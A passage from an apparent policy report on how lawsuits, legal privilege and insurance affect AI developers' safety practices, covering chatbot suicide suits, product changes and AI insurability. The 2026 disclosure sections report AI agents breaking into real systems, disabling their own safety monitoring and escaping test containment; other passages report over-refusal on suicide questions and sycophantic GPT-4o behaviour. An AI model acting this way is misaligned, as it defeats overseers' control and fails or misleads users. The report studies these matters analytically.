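The participants answered a survey and didn't deliberate as a jury would. Viscusi's two accounts also differ. The summary of the original article reports that analysing the risk made punitive awards more frequent, but the later article reports that it only made them larger.

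Participants may also have had a good reason to blame the carmaker. The safer design cost $4 million per life saved, which was too much if a life was valued at the regulator's figure of $3 million. But Viscusi puts the value suggested by economic research at the time at about $7 million, and on that figure the company should have adopted the safer design. This would justify punishing the company, but not punishing it more for having done a cost-benefit analysis.

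Real verdicts are even harder to interpret. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a fuel fire in a Chevrolet Malibu burned six people. The jury had heard about a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer valued each death at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. According to the plaintiffs, moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. Viscusi calculates that with a sensible value for a life, preventing the fires was worth about $77 per car. GM's analysis was therefore badly wrong, so we can't infer from the verdict how jurors would treat a company whose analysis was right.

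Judges often reduce such awards. A lawsuit over a fire in a Ford Pinto made corporate risk analysis notorious. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge later reduced to $3.5 million. Ford's analysis was about fires in rollovers, not the rear-end collisions at issue in the trial. MacCoun wrote in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Viscusi's finding should surprise nobody after the controversy over the Pinto.

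An AI developer could expect similar treatment or worse. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that a sample of state judges made fewer errors than mock jurors, whose errors were largest in cases with a low probability of a large loss. A lawsuit over an AI catastrophe would be that kind of case.

But Viscusi's participants were reacting to a decision to trade lives against money, not to a safety test. A developer can run containment tests without writing down how large a risk of catastrophe it would accept for an earlier release. Viscusi's findings therefore give developers more reason to avoid explaining why they accept a risk than to avoid testing for it. Losing those explanations would still matter, because the Hand formula requires comparing the risk with the cost of reducing it.

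### Forbidden words and confidential reports

Viscusi thinks these verdicts led carmakers to stop analysing risks in writing. His main example is a faulty GM ignition switch that could turn off a moving car and disable its airbags. An engineering manager wrote in 2005 that a better switch would cost 90 cents a car, plus $400,000 for machinery. By 2007, GM had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it did not tell regulators about the defect until 2014. Viscusi found no sign that anyone had estimated how many lives a recall would save.

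GM had told its staff not to use words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in their reports. Officials classified the switch as a matter of customer convenience. GM later attributed 13 deaths to it. The government valued a life at $9.1 million in transport policy, so preventing those deaths would have been worth $118 million, more than the recall would have cost. By January 2015, the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims.

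The list of forbidden words suggests that GM was thinking about lawsuits, but Viscusi admits that nobody knows whether lawsuits caused GM's poor safety culture. GM also had reasons to hide defects from regulators and customers. If its silence was a legal strategy, it was a poor one, because the company spent $4.1 billion on recalls in 2014.

Companies can also keep written findings out of court through legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers and material prepared for a lawsuit, but not the underlying facts. After a cyberattack, for example, a plaintiff can ask an engineer under oath whether the company had encrypted its data, but may be unable to see the investigators' report on what went wrong.

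Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how the threat of lawsuits affects companies that have been hacked. Lawyers now run much of the response, mainly because their involvement is supposed to keep the findings confidential. They often tell investigators not to recommend improvements, and they restrict who inside the company may see the conclusions. As a result, the engineers responsible for preventing further attacks may never read a full account of what happened.

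The tests judges use to decide whether a report is privileged make this worse. According to Schwarcz and colleagues, judges consider who hired and supervised the investigators, and whether the investigators worked with anyone besides the outside lawyers. A company that shares the report widely enough to learn from it may lose the right to keep it secret.

The damage can spread beyond the company. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that insurers often can't find out which safeguards were in place when an attack succeeded, partly because the lawyers they supply sometimes don't want anyone to record it. Schwarcz and Wolff expect greater liability to produce similar behaviour at AI companies. If a model escaped from a test, a lawyer might want the written account to cover only what happened, while the safety team would need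 to know why it happened and what else might fail.

Meta may have restricted research in this way. In September 2025, two former researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, told a US Senate subcommittee that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on harm to children in virtual reality. The *Washington Post* reported that Meta had suggested researchers could make sensitive work less risky for the company by involving lawyers, so that legal privilege would cover their communications, or by describing their findings more vaguely. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since the start of 2022.

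The following month, a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that privilege did not protect some of Meta's legal advice about research on teenagers, because its lawyers had apparently urged researchers to block or limit findings that could increase its liability. Meta replied that these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings. The ruling is more direct evidence than Viscusi's inference about GM, because it concerns what lawyers told researchers to do. But Meta was still doing the research, and the dispute is about how much its lawyers limited it. A leak of internal studies in 2021 had also given the company reasons other than lawsuits to be nervous.

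### How lawsuits bring dangers to light

Lawsuits can also force companies to reveal what they would rather hide. Fear of lawsuits may have made GM's staff less willing to discuss a defective ignition switch, but a lawsuit helped to expose the defect. The family of Brooke Melton, who died in a crash in Georgia in 2010, sued GM and hired an engineer to examine the switch in her car. He compared it with a newer one and discovered that GM had changed the design without changing the part number.

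Jacob and Shapira (2022) argue in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* that one of the main benefits of negligence law is that it produces information about how companies behave. Under strict liability, a trial mostly establishes whether the defendant caused the harm. Under negligence, lawyers also ask what the defendant knew, whether it could have prevented the harm and how it compares with its competitors. Customers can use the answers to judge whether the company will do the same thing again. Journalists can quote court documents with little fear of a libel suit, so the answers may spread widely.

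Jacob and Shapira think this explains why some doctors' organisations lobbied for strict liability in the 1990s. Insurance would pay the damages either way, but a finding of negligence could ruin a doctor's reputation. Fluet and Mungan reach a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Informational Properties of Liability Regimes*. When a judgment also damages the defendant's reputation, strict liability becomes less attractive to society in the typical case, where courts don't usually hold defendants liable.

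Reputation can encourage a company to look for dangers. Jacob and Shapira cite a study that found that after a plane crash, the airline's share price fell if the *Wall Street Journal* blamed its maintenance, but not if the paper blamed the weather or another outside cause. An airline that investigates its own maintenance may prevent a crash that would drive customers away. But they report that markets react only mildly when a company harms strangers, for instance by polluting, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be strangers.

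A record of testing can also help a company defend itself. In the Raine case, for example, OpenAI has pointed to its testing. In the earlier example with the partial fix, the developer would run the test if the record cut the victims' chance of winning to below 10%, because its expected cost would then be less than $2 million. The record seems unlikely to help that much once the jury has learned that the company knew about the flaw and released the model anyway. If the company uses an investigation to prove that it was careful, it will also probably lose privilege over the findings and have to let the plaintiff read them.

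Discovery can only reveal documents that exist. The Melton family's engineer didn't need GM's documents to see that the switch had changed, because he had two switches to compare. Someone injured by an AI system usually has nothing similar to examine, because the model runs on the developer's servers and may have been changed or retired by the time of the trial. Plaintiffs therefore depend more on the developer's records, which gives the developer more reason not to keep them. A lawsuit over a chatbot injury may uncover evidence of a catastrophic danger, but only by chance.

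### What AI developers disclosed in 2026

AI developers have published some information that could help plaintiffs. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic faulted the models as well as the misconfiguration. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it published a conclusion that a plaintiff's lawyer could quote in court: the models had behaved recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real.

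These disclosures are evidence against the simplest prediction, that a developer facing liability will hide whatever it can. They are weaker evidence that developers would disclose the most dangerous things they learn. When a model breaks into another company's system, that company may discover the intrusion anyway, so the developer gains less by keeping quiet. A misconfigured test is also easy to fix, and developers have least to lose by investigating problems they can fix. But on 20 October OpenAI also described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring and admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

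Some disclosures came late, which can delay repairs to the breached systems. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Most of OpenAI's 19 cases also dated from May or June. Lawyers worried about liability could have caused such delays, but so could slow detection or a long investigation, and the dates alone aren't enough to establish the cause.

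Anthropic also withheld from the public evidence that it had shown to METR, an independent evaluator. It gave METR access to internal data on how fast its models were improving, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers speed up. This reason is plausible and unrelated to lawsuits, though a company protecting its trade secrets might give the same one. Evidence about the pace of progress would also be of little use to an injured plaintiff. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the effect of liability, and a company that wanted to avoid knowledge would probably not have given METR access.

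### Why voluntary disclosure is hard to interpret

Disclosure laws can strongly affect what companies reveal about dangers, as cybersecurity shows. American states required companies to report breaches of personal data, but they did not have to report most other attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that most companies kept quiet about those other attacks because they feared lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputation. As a result, insurers knew something about data breaches but very little about other attacks, and a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them.

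Developers likewise have no duty to report many AI incidents. California's SB 53 requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state, but a break-in that injures nobody may not qualify. Much of what developers disclosed in 2026 was therefore probably voluntary, although the White House has pressed them since October to disclose incidents immediately. A company can stop disclosing voluntarily whenever it becomes too expensive, and might do so after the first large verdict that relies on a published incident report.

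The number of incidents that a developer publishes is also a poor measure of how open it is. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents a year. One monitors its models closely, detects 60 incidents and publishes 19 of them. The other hardly monitors its models, detects five and publishes all five. The second developer publishes fewer incidents even though it discloses everything it knows, and it looks safer only because it detects so few.

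Nobody outside a company can count the tests it decided not to run or the conclusions its staff decided not to write down. A lawsuit may reveal what a developer knew, but it will seldom reveal what the developer could have learned and chose not to. An independent tester might reveal this by finding a danger the developer missed, but the developer decides whether to allow such testing unless the law requires it.

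## What have AI developers changed since they began to be sued?

Since October 2024, families and state governments have sued chatbot makers over suicides, killings and other injuries, and the makers have changed how their products treat children and people in distress. Such changes are easier to observe than any tests that developers did not run. The harms in these lawsuits are also concrete, so the record is only indirect evidence of how developers would respond to liability for a catastrophe that has never happened.

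### The suits and where they stand

Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed court dockets and found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI and Google came closest to testing the law. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas that a character had expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia withdrew the case for good in October. The docket doesn't disclose the terms, so other developers can't learn from it what a death is likely to cost them.

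Character.AI filed for bankruptcy three days before the Garcia case ended. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) mentions serious revenue problems as well as the lawsuits, so one can't blame the lawsuits alone. Disney is to buy some of the company's assets for $20 million, according to Talk 650 KSTE's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy* (2026). Other assets may bring in more money, but the sale supports Trout's warning that victims could collect far less than a start-up's valuation.

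Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Their *First Amended Complaint* pleads negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and points out that the chatbot directed him to sources of help more than 100 times, as *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports.

The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used. The Raines allege that Altman brought its launch forward to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. In a later case, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "compressed months of safety testing into a single week". OpenAI responded to the Raines that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release,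 according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It has also pleaded that its testing was state of the art.

Both accounts could be partly true. In July 2024, before any of these suits, the *Washington Post* reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush new tests for catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, before GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. Even if it did rush the tests, longer testing for biological weapons risks would not have shown how the model treats a suicidal teenager, so the Raines would still have to prove that better testing could have saved their son. But jurors who heard about the rush might think the company reckless. Suits over concrete injuries may therefore give developers some reason to test properly for speculative ones.

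Other plaintiffs blame ChatGPT for violence. In a Connecticut case, a woman was killed by her son, and her estate alleges that the chatbot had validated his delusion that she was conspiring against him. OpenAI tried to stop a related federal suit, but in April 2026 a judge let it continue, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A woman in Florida alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI answered that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

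These cases are moving slowly. In February 2026, a California judge combined 12 of them, including the Raine and Connecticut cases, and paused them until a single trial judge took over. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026) records that OpenAI supported combining the cases, while the Raines and the Connecticut estate opposed it.

State governments have since joined in. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were not. Oregon sued in November, asking for at least $2 billion and stronger safeguards (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). OpenAI earns $2 billion in about 18 days, so one such award would hurt the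 company without threatening its survival, but ten could threaten it.

Iowa's suit comes closest to seeking liability for a speculative catastrophic harm. It includes a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, and the states cite the company's admissions about the break-in at Hugging Face. If that count succeeds, a developer could be liable for a near miss even if no one died.

### What changed, and did it help?

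The table lists the main changes and asks of each whether harm fell and what users lost.

| Date | Change | Public evidence that harm fell | Useful service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI adds crisis messages, disclaimers and stricter content limits for minors | No outcome data | Very little |
| September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | No outcome data | Little, since families choose them |
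| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress | Fewer bad answers in the company's tests | Some harmless conversations |
| October 2025 | OpenAI rewrites its policy on legal and medical advice | None, since the model's behaviour stayed the same | None, for the same reason |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | One reporter's test a year later | All open-ended chat for teenagers on the site |
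| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages | No outcome data | Restrictions on adults it mistakes for minors |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A newer model did better in the company's tests | A model that some users preferred |

The best evidence concerns people in crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, which was about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The company tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated grader approved 91% of the updated model's answers, compared with 77% for the previous version. ChatGPT was also passing conversations with signs of acute distress to models that OpenAI thought would handle them better, according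 to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

OpenAI designed and graded these tests itself. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave the same 120 risky prompts to GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o, and counted 63 harmful answers from GPT-5 and 52 from GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the group had tested GPT-5 before the October update and had bypassed the ChatGPT app, which has extra protections. The objection is reasonable, but it also means that the group's test can't confirm the improvement OpenAI reported.

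Counting bad answers also doesn't measure deaths. The United States has about 49,000 suicides a year, and the number can change by more than a thousand from one year to the next. If ChatGPT contributed to 100 deaths a year and the new model prevented half of them, the difference would be too small to see in national statistics. OpenAI could learn more by introducing such updates gradually and comparing users who have the new model with similar users who don't have it yet.

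### Refusals, disclaimers and restrictions on minors

A chatbot can avoid most bad answers about suicide by refusing to discuss it, but this also fails people who want help or information. Fortune (2025) reported on a study of this problem by the research institute RAND, published the day the Raines sued. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini avoided giving specific instructions but were inconsistent on less extreme questions that could still be dangerous. Gemini was the least likely to answer any question about suicide, even one about basic statistics, and the lead researcher thought Google might have gone too far.

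Google had been a defendant in the Garcia case for ten months, while OpenAI had not yet faced the Raine suit. That fits the theory that lawsuits cause excessive refusal, but three companies are far too few to test it, and Google may have been just as cautious before Garcia sued. Researchers could better use the study as a baseline, by putting the same questions to newer models and counting both the dangerous answers and the needless refusals.

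In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns, which made it less useful to many people without such problems. He promised to relax the restrictions. This shows that a developer has commercial reasons to undo needless refusals, unlike a doctor who earns a fee for a needless scan.

The restrictions may still have been worth their cost. Suppose they cost each of 800 million users one cent a week, or $8 million a week in total, and that a life is worth $10 million. The restrictions were a real precaution if they prevented one death a week, but if they prevented only one a month, they cost more than three times what they saved. OpenAI hasn't published what the restrictions cost users or how many deaths they prevented, so Altman's admission proves that users lost something but not that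 the company was acting defensively.

OpenAI's rules on professional advice look more defensive. In October 2025 it published a policy against using ChatGPT for tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. When people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health questions, OpenAI said the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. In January 2026 it introduced a health service inside ChatGPT. The parents of a woman with epilepsy have since sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

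A written rule that doesn't change the model's answers can't prevent many injuries, but it may help the developer in court. In the Raine case, OpenAI has already blamed the user's "misuse" of ChatGPT. ChatGPT still answers medical questions, however, so the fear that liability would make models refuse whole subjects has not come true in medicine.

In November 2025 Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, though they could still use other features such as making videos. A year later, Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried to reproduce the conversations described in a suit by Kentucky and could not. One journalist's attempt is weak evidence, and it can't show whether teenagers moved to a more dangerous chatbot. The restriction may have helped children who had become dependent on a character, but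 it was a loss for those who used the site to write stories. The company gave up less than it might seem, since by its own account minors made up under 10% of its users.

Parental controls burden users less because families can decide whether to use them. They also protect fewer children, because parents have to set them up and the child has to use the linked account. A safety feature doesn't necessarily lower a company's legal exposure. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins with the words "Not so" and a footnote citing OpenAI's web page on parental controls.

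Automatic age estimation reaches children whose parents do nothing, but it also restricts some adults who are mistaken for minors. Suppose that 5% of a chatbot's 100 million users are minors, and that the system recognises 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would restrict 4.5 million minors and 4.75 million adults. OpenAI lets adults prove their age, but some won't want to provide a selfie or an identity document to lift the restrictions.

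Removing GPT-4o probably prevented some bad answers. In OpenAI's tests, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so the removal came too late to affect most people. Some of the remaining users were strongly attached to the model, and they may have had the most to lose from its removal while also being the most at risk.

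### Why it is hard to credit the lawsuits

On the day the Raine family sued OpenAI and asked the court to order parental controls, the company announced that it would introduce them. OpenAI had probably begun the work earlier, since a company can't plan a product in a few hours. The suit may have affected when OpenAI announced the controls more than whether it built them.

OpenAI had also corrected dangerous behaviour before the Raines sued. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. In early August it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion, and added reminders to take a break. Nobody had yet sued OpenAI over a suicide, although the Garcia case had shown that such a lawsuit was possible.

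Several other pressures arrived at about the same time as the Raine suit:

- The press covered Adam Raine's death on the day his parents sued. Earlier that month, Reuters had revealed that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta then tightened its restrictions for teenagers.
- Forty-four attorneys general warned AI companies in August 2025 that they would answer for harming children. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from seven companies in September.
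- California passed a law in October that lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and another that bars developers from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Ramakrishnan notes that legislators were mostly thinking of harms such as chatbot-induced suicides, so the lawsuits may have influenced companies partly through new statutes.
- Former employees and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of neglecting safety, and the states now quote some of them in their complaints, as Bernard and Hendrix report.

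The companies' own explanations don't settle whether the lawsuits prompted these changes. Character.AI attributed its ban on open-ended chat for minors to news reports and questions from regulators. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) promises to keep improving its technology "independent of any litigation". Both companies had a reason to play down the lawsuits, since a defendant that says a suit led it to make its product safer comes close to admitting that the old product was dangerous.

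In California, the risk of making that admission depends on the legal claim. A plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage repairs. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases. It thought a mass manufacturer would improve its product anyway, to avoid further lawsuits. The Raines plead both negligence and strict product liability, so a jury may hear about OpenAI's later improvements. OpenAI made them despite that risk, which supports the court's view.

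Liability is clearly the cause of a developer's change only when a court orders it. In April 2026, a judge told OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended after his former girlfriend sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). But that order concerned one known user, and no court could identify in advance the person who will misuse a model to cause a catastrophe.

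The lawsuits probably sped up some changes and made them more extensive. Crisis messages, parental controls and age checks respond closely to what the plaintiffs alleged, and the companies made most of these changes within about a year of a major suit. But publicity and regulators would probably still have produced several of them if every lawsuit had disappeared in August 2025.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

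OpenAI took a more costly precaution after an incident that injured nobody. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, it trained frontier models without live internet access and had its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

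The pause may have been expensive even though OpenAI kept selling its existing models. If it delayed the next model by 11 days, and that model would have earned an extra $20 million a day, the pause cost $220 million. That would be worth spending for a company worth $300 billion if it lowered the chance of ruin by at least about 0.07 percentage points, and for society if it lowered the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by at least about 0.02 percentage points. Nobody has shown that the pause lowered either risk by that much, but the new containment, unlike a disclaimer, could plausibly stop a model from escaping.

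No published account appears to attribute the pause to liability. OpenAI linked it to the incident. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes much of the political pressure that was building at about the same time. On 29 September, Senator Josh Hawley announced a bill to make AI companies liable for recklessly designed agents, and executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Hawley held a hearing on rogue agents the next day. These events came after the pause had begun, so they could have influenced OpenAI's decision only if the company anticipated them.

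Fear of liability could still have contributed to the pause. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July, so a plaintiff could easily have called a second, more harmful escape foreseeable. A jury might have added punitive damages if the company had carried on as usual. But managers who feared a catastrophe, a new law or the anger of their own staff would also have had reason to pause. The case shows that a developer will sometimes make a large, immediate sacrifice because of a near miss, but not that liability was the reason.

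### What would show an effect on catastrophic risk?

Researchers would need to compare what developers did about biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before and after their liability changed, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Anthropic introduced much stricter safeguards against helping people make biological weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI followed in July. Neither had been sued over a biological weapon. Both were applying their own published frameworks, which called for stronger protection once a model might be dangerous enough. The possibility of being sued had existed all along, so it can't explain why they acted in those months, though it might help explain why they had adopted the frameworks.

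A proper study would compare a group whose liability changed with one whose liability did not, as the research on Michigan's fuel tanks did. Suppose a developer raises its spending on containment from 2% to 3% of its computing budget in the year after a major lawsuit, while rivals that nobody has sued go from 2% to 2.8%. The lawsuit would then seem to account for only 0.2 percentage points of the increase. That estimate could be too low, because the rivals may have spent more for fear of being sued next. With only a handful of frontier developers to study, one unusual company could also produce the whole result.

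Changes in the law don't create good comparison groups either. The EU's new product liability rules apply only in Europe, but a developer normally trains one model for the whole world. If European liability leads it to improve containment, its American customers get the same improvement, and a researcher comparing Europe with America would find no difference. Filters that a company can switch on country by country would be easier to study.

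Spending is also a poor measure of safety, since a developer can spend money on the wrong precaution or relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. A better measure would come from outside testers who attack successive models in the same way and record how often they obtain dangerous help or get a model to leave its test environment. If their success rate fell faster at companies whose liability had risen, and those companies' models refused legitimate users no more often than before, that would be good evidence of caution.

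The lawsuits may make this research harder. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the state suits accuse OpenAI of failing to keep a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Researchers could check that pledge because it was specific and public. Lawyers at other companies now have a reason to advise against similar pledges.

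## Can insurers turn liability for AI catastrophes into safety requirements?

Insurers can examine a developer's precautions before anything goes wrong, whereas courts do so only afterward. Because liability insurance pays the damages that a policyholder owes its victims, an insurer has a financial reason to check those precautions and can refuse to sell a policy if they are too weak. In theory, it will estimate the risk, inspect the developer, require certain safeguards and lower the premium when the danger falls. The developer would then pay for the risk every year, even if the catastrophe never happens.

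In Ramakrishnan's example, the developer has $5 billion in assets and a model that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. Under strict liability, it adopts only the basic safety regime. Suppose the law makes the developer buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer can see which regime the developer has and charges a premium equal to the expected payout.

| Safety regime | Price | Risk of catastrophe | Developer's own expected loss | Premium | Developer's total cost |
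|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100m | $400m | $500m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $50m | $200m | $260m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $25m | $100m | $175m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $5m | $20m | $225m |

The developer now chooses the advanced regime, and it would choose the comprehensive one if it had more than $32.5 billion of cover. But it would not buy the policy voluntarily, because it expects to pay only $60 million without insurance.

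Insurance can also make a company less careful, a problem called moral hazard. For example, if a policy covered all the damages from a $10 billion accident and the premium stayed the same whatever the developer did, the developer would save little by preventing the accident.

### What an insurer needs

To set the right premium, an insurer needs records of past losses, or at least a good model of how losses arise. It must be able to inspect its customers, and it must know which safeguards work. It also needs losses that don't all happen at once.

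Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay between $80 million and $120 million in almost every year. If all the businesses use the same AI model and its failures hit them all at once, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so the second case is a real possibility.

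Insurers often judge a new risk by criteria that the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) condenses them to six, including that losses be accidental and that buyer and seller can agree on a premium. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, applied a nine-part version to generative AI in October 2025. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, AI failed three criteria outright, had significant trouble with five and passed one. CSIS discusses the three failures as maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry (the customer knows far more about its use of AI than the insurer does), but its summary lists loss frequency instead of average loss.

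CSIS illustrates how unpredictable the average loss is by comparing an error by Air Canada's chatbot, which cost 812 Canadian dollars, with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These are different kinds of loss, which an insurer could price separately, as it does car crashes and shipwrecks. Information asymmetry is harder to fix. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought that their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in another survey only one business in five reported mature arrangements for governing autonomous agents. Insurers know even less about the most dangerous models when developers restrict access to them. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that insurers had to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

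### Exclusions and small policies

Many ordinary business policies don't mention AI, so insurers may have to pay for AI losses they never priced. The industry calls this silent cover. In 2025 and 2026, American insurers began preparing to end it with exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from a policy's coverage. A generative AI exclusion for general liability policies, introduced by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording, took effect in January 2026.

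CSIS notes that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. *The Information* reported in April that state regulators had approved more than 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by August, 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force and no state-approved product replaced the lost cover. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the exclusions were still spreading through general and professional liability policies in November.

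The 80% figure doesn't measure how many businesses have lost cover, because insurers can choose whether to use an approved exclusion. AIG, for example, had no plans to use the one it filed. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

A few specialist insurers already do roughly what the theory predicts. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) requires customers to obtain a safety certificate and has outsiders test their systems every quarter. Munich Re agrees on an error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system exceeds it. But AIUC covers at most $50 million per customer, and its competitor Armilla at most $25 million.

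Frontier developers can buy some insurance, but not nearly enough to cover a catastrophe. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. If better safeguards cut the yearly risk of a $200 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, society would save $1.8 billion a year in expected harm. Insurers liable for $300 million would save only $2.7 million a year in expected payouts, perhaps enough to employ a handful of engineers.

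OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. This would help them set money aside, but it wouldn't give them an independent inspector.

### Are the insurers being cautious or defensive?

An exclusion lowers the insurer's losses, but it reduces harm only if the customer then acts more safely. Silent cover is bad for safety because the premium doesn't depend on how the customer uses AI and nobody inspects that use. A solvent company that loses this cover has to pay for its own accidents, so it has more reason to prevent them. A small company that could never have paid gains much less reason to be careful, and its victims lose the insurer's money. Exclusions are therefore most likely to encourage caution at companies that can pay for accidents themselves.

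Some of the exclusion wording is plainly defensive. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could lose its cover because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a complaint, even if AI had nothing to do with the accident, and no precaution could prevent that. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) predicts disputes between insurers and customers over what the new exclusions mean.

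CSIS worries that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI, since many companies won't do business with an uninsured supplier. Its study received funding from Fathom, a non-profit that developed one of the remedies the study recommends. Abraham and Sharkey, whose objection CSIS discusses, think worries about insurability are overstated or unfounded. They note that insurers are already paying some AI claims under ordinary policies, and they expect a specialist market to develop as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about the market, but the cyber market grew large without making its customers much safer.

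### What went wrong with cyber insurance

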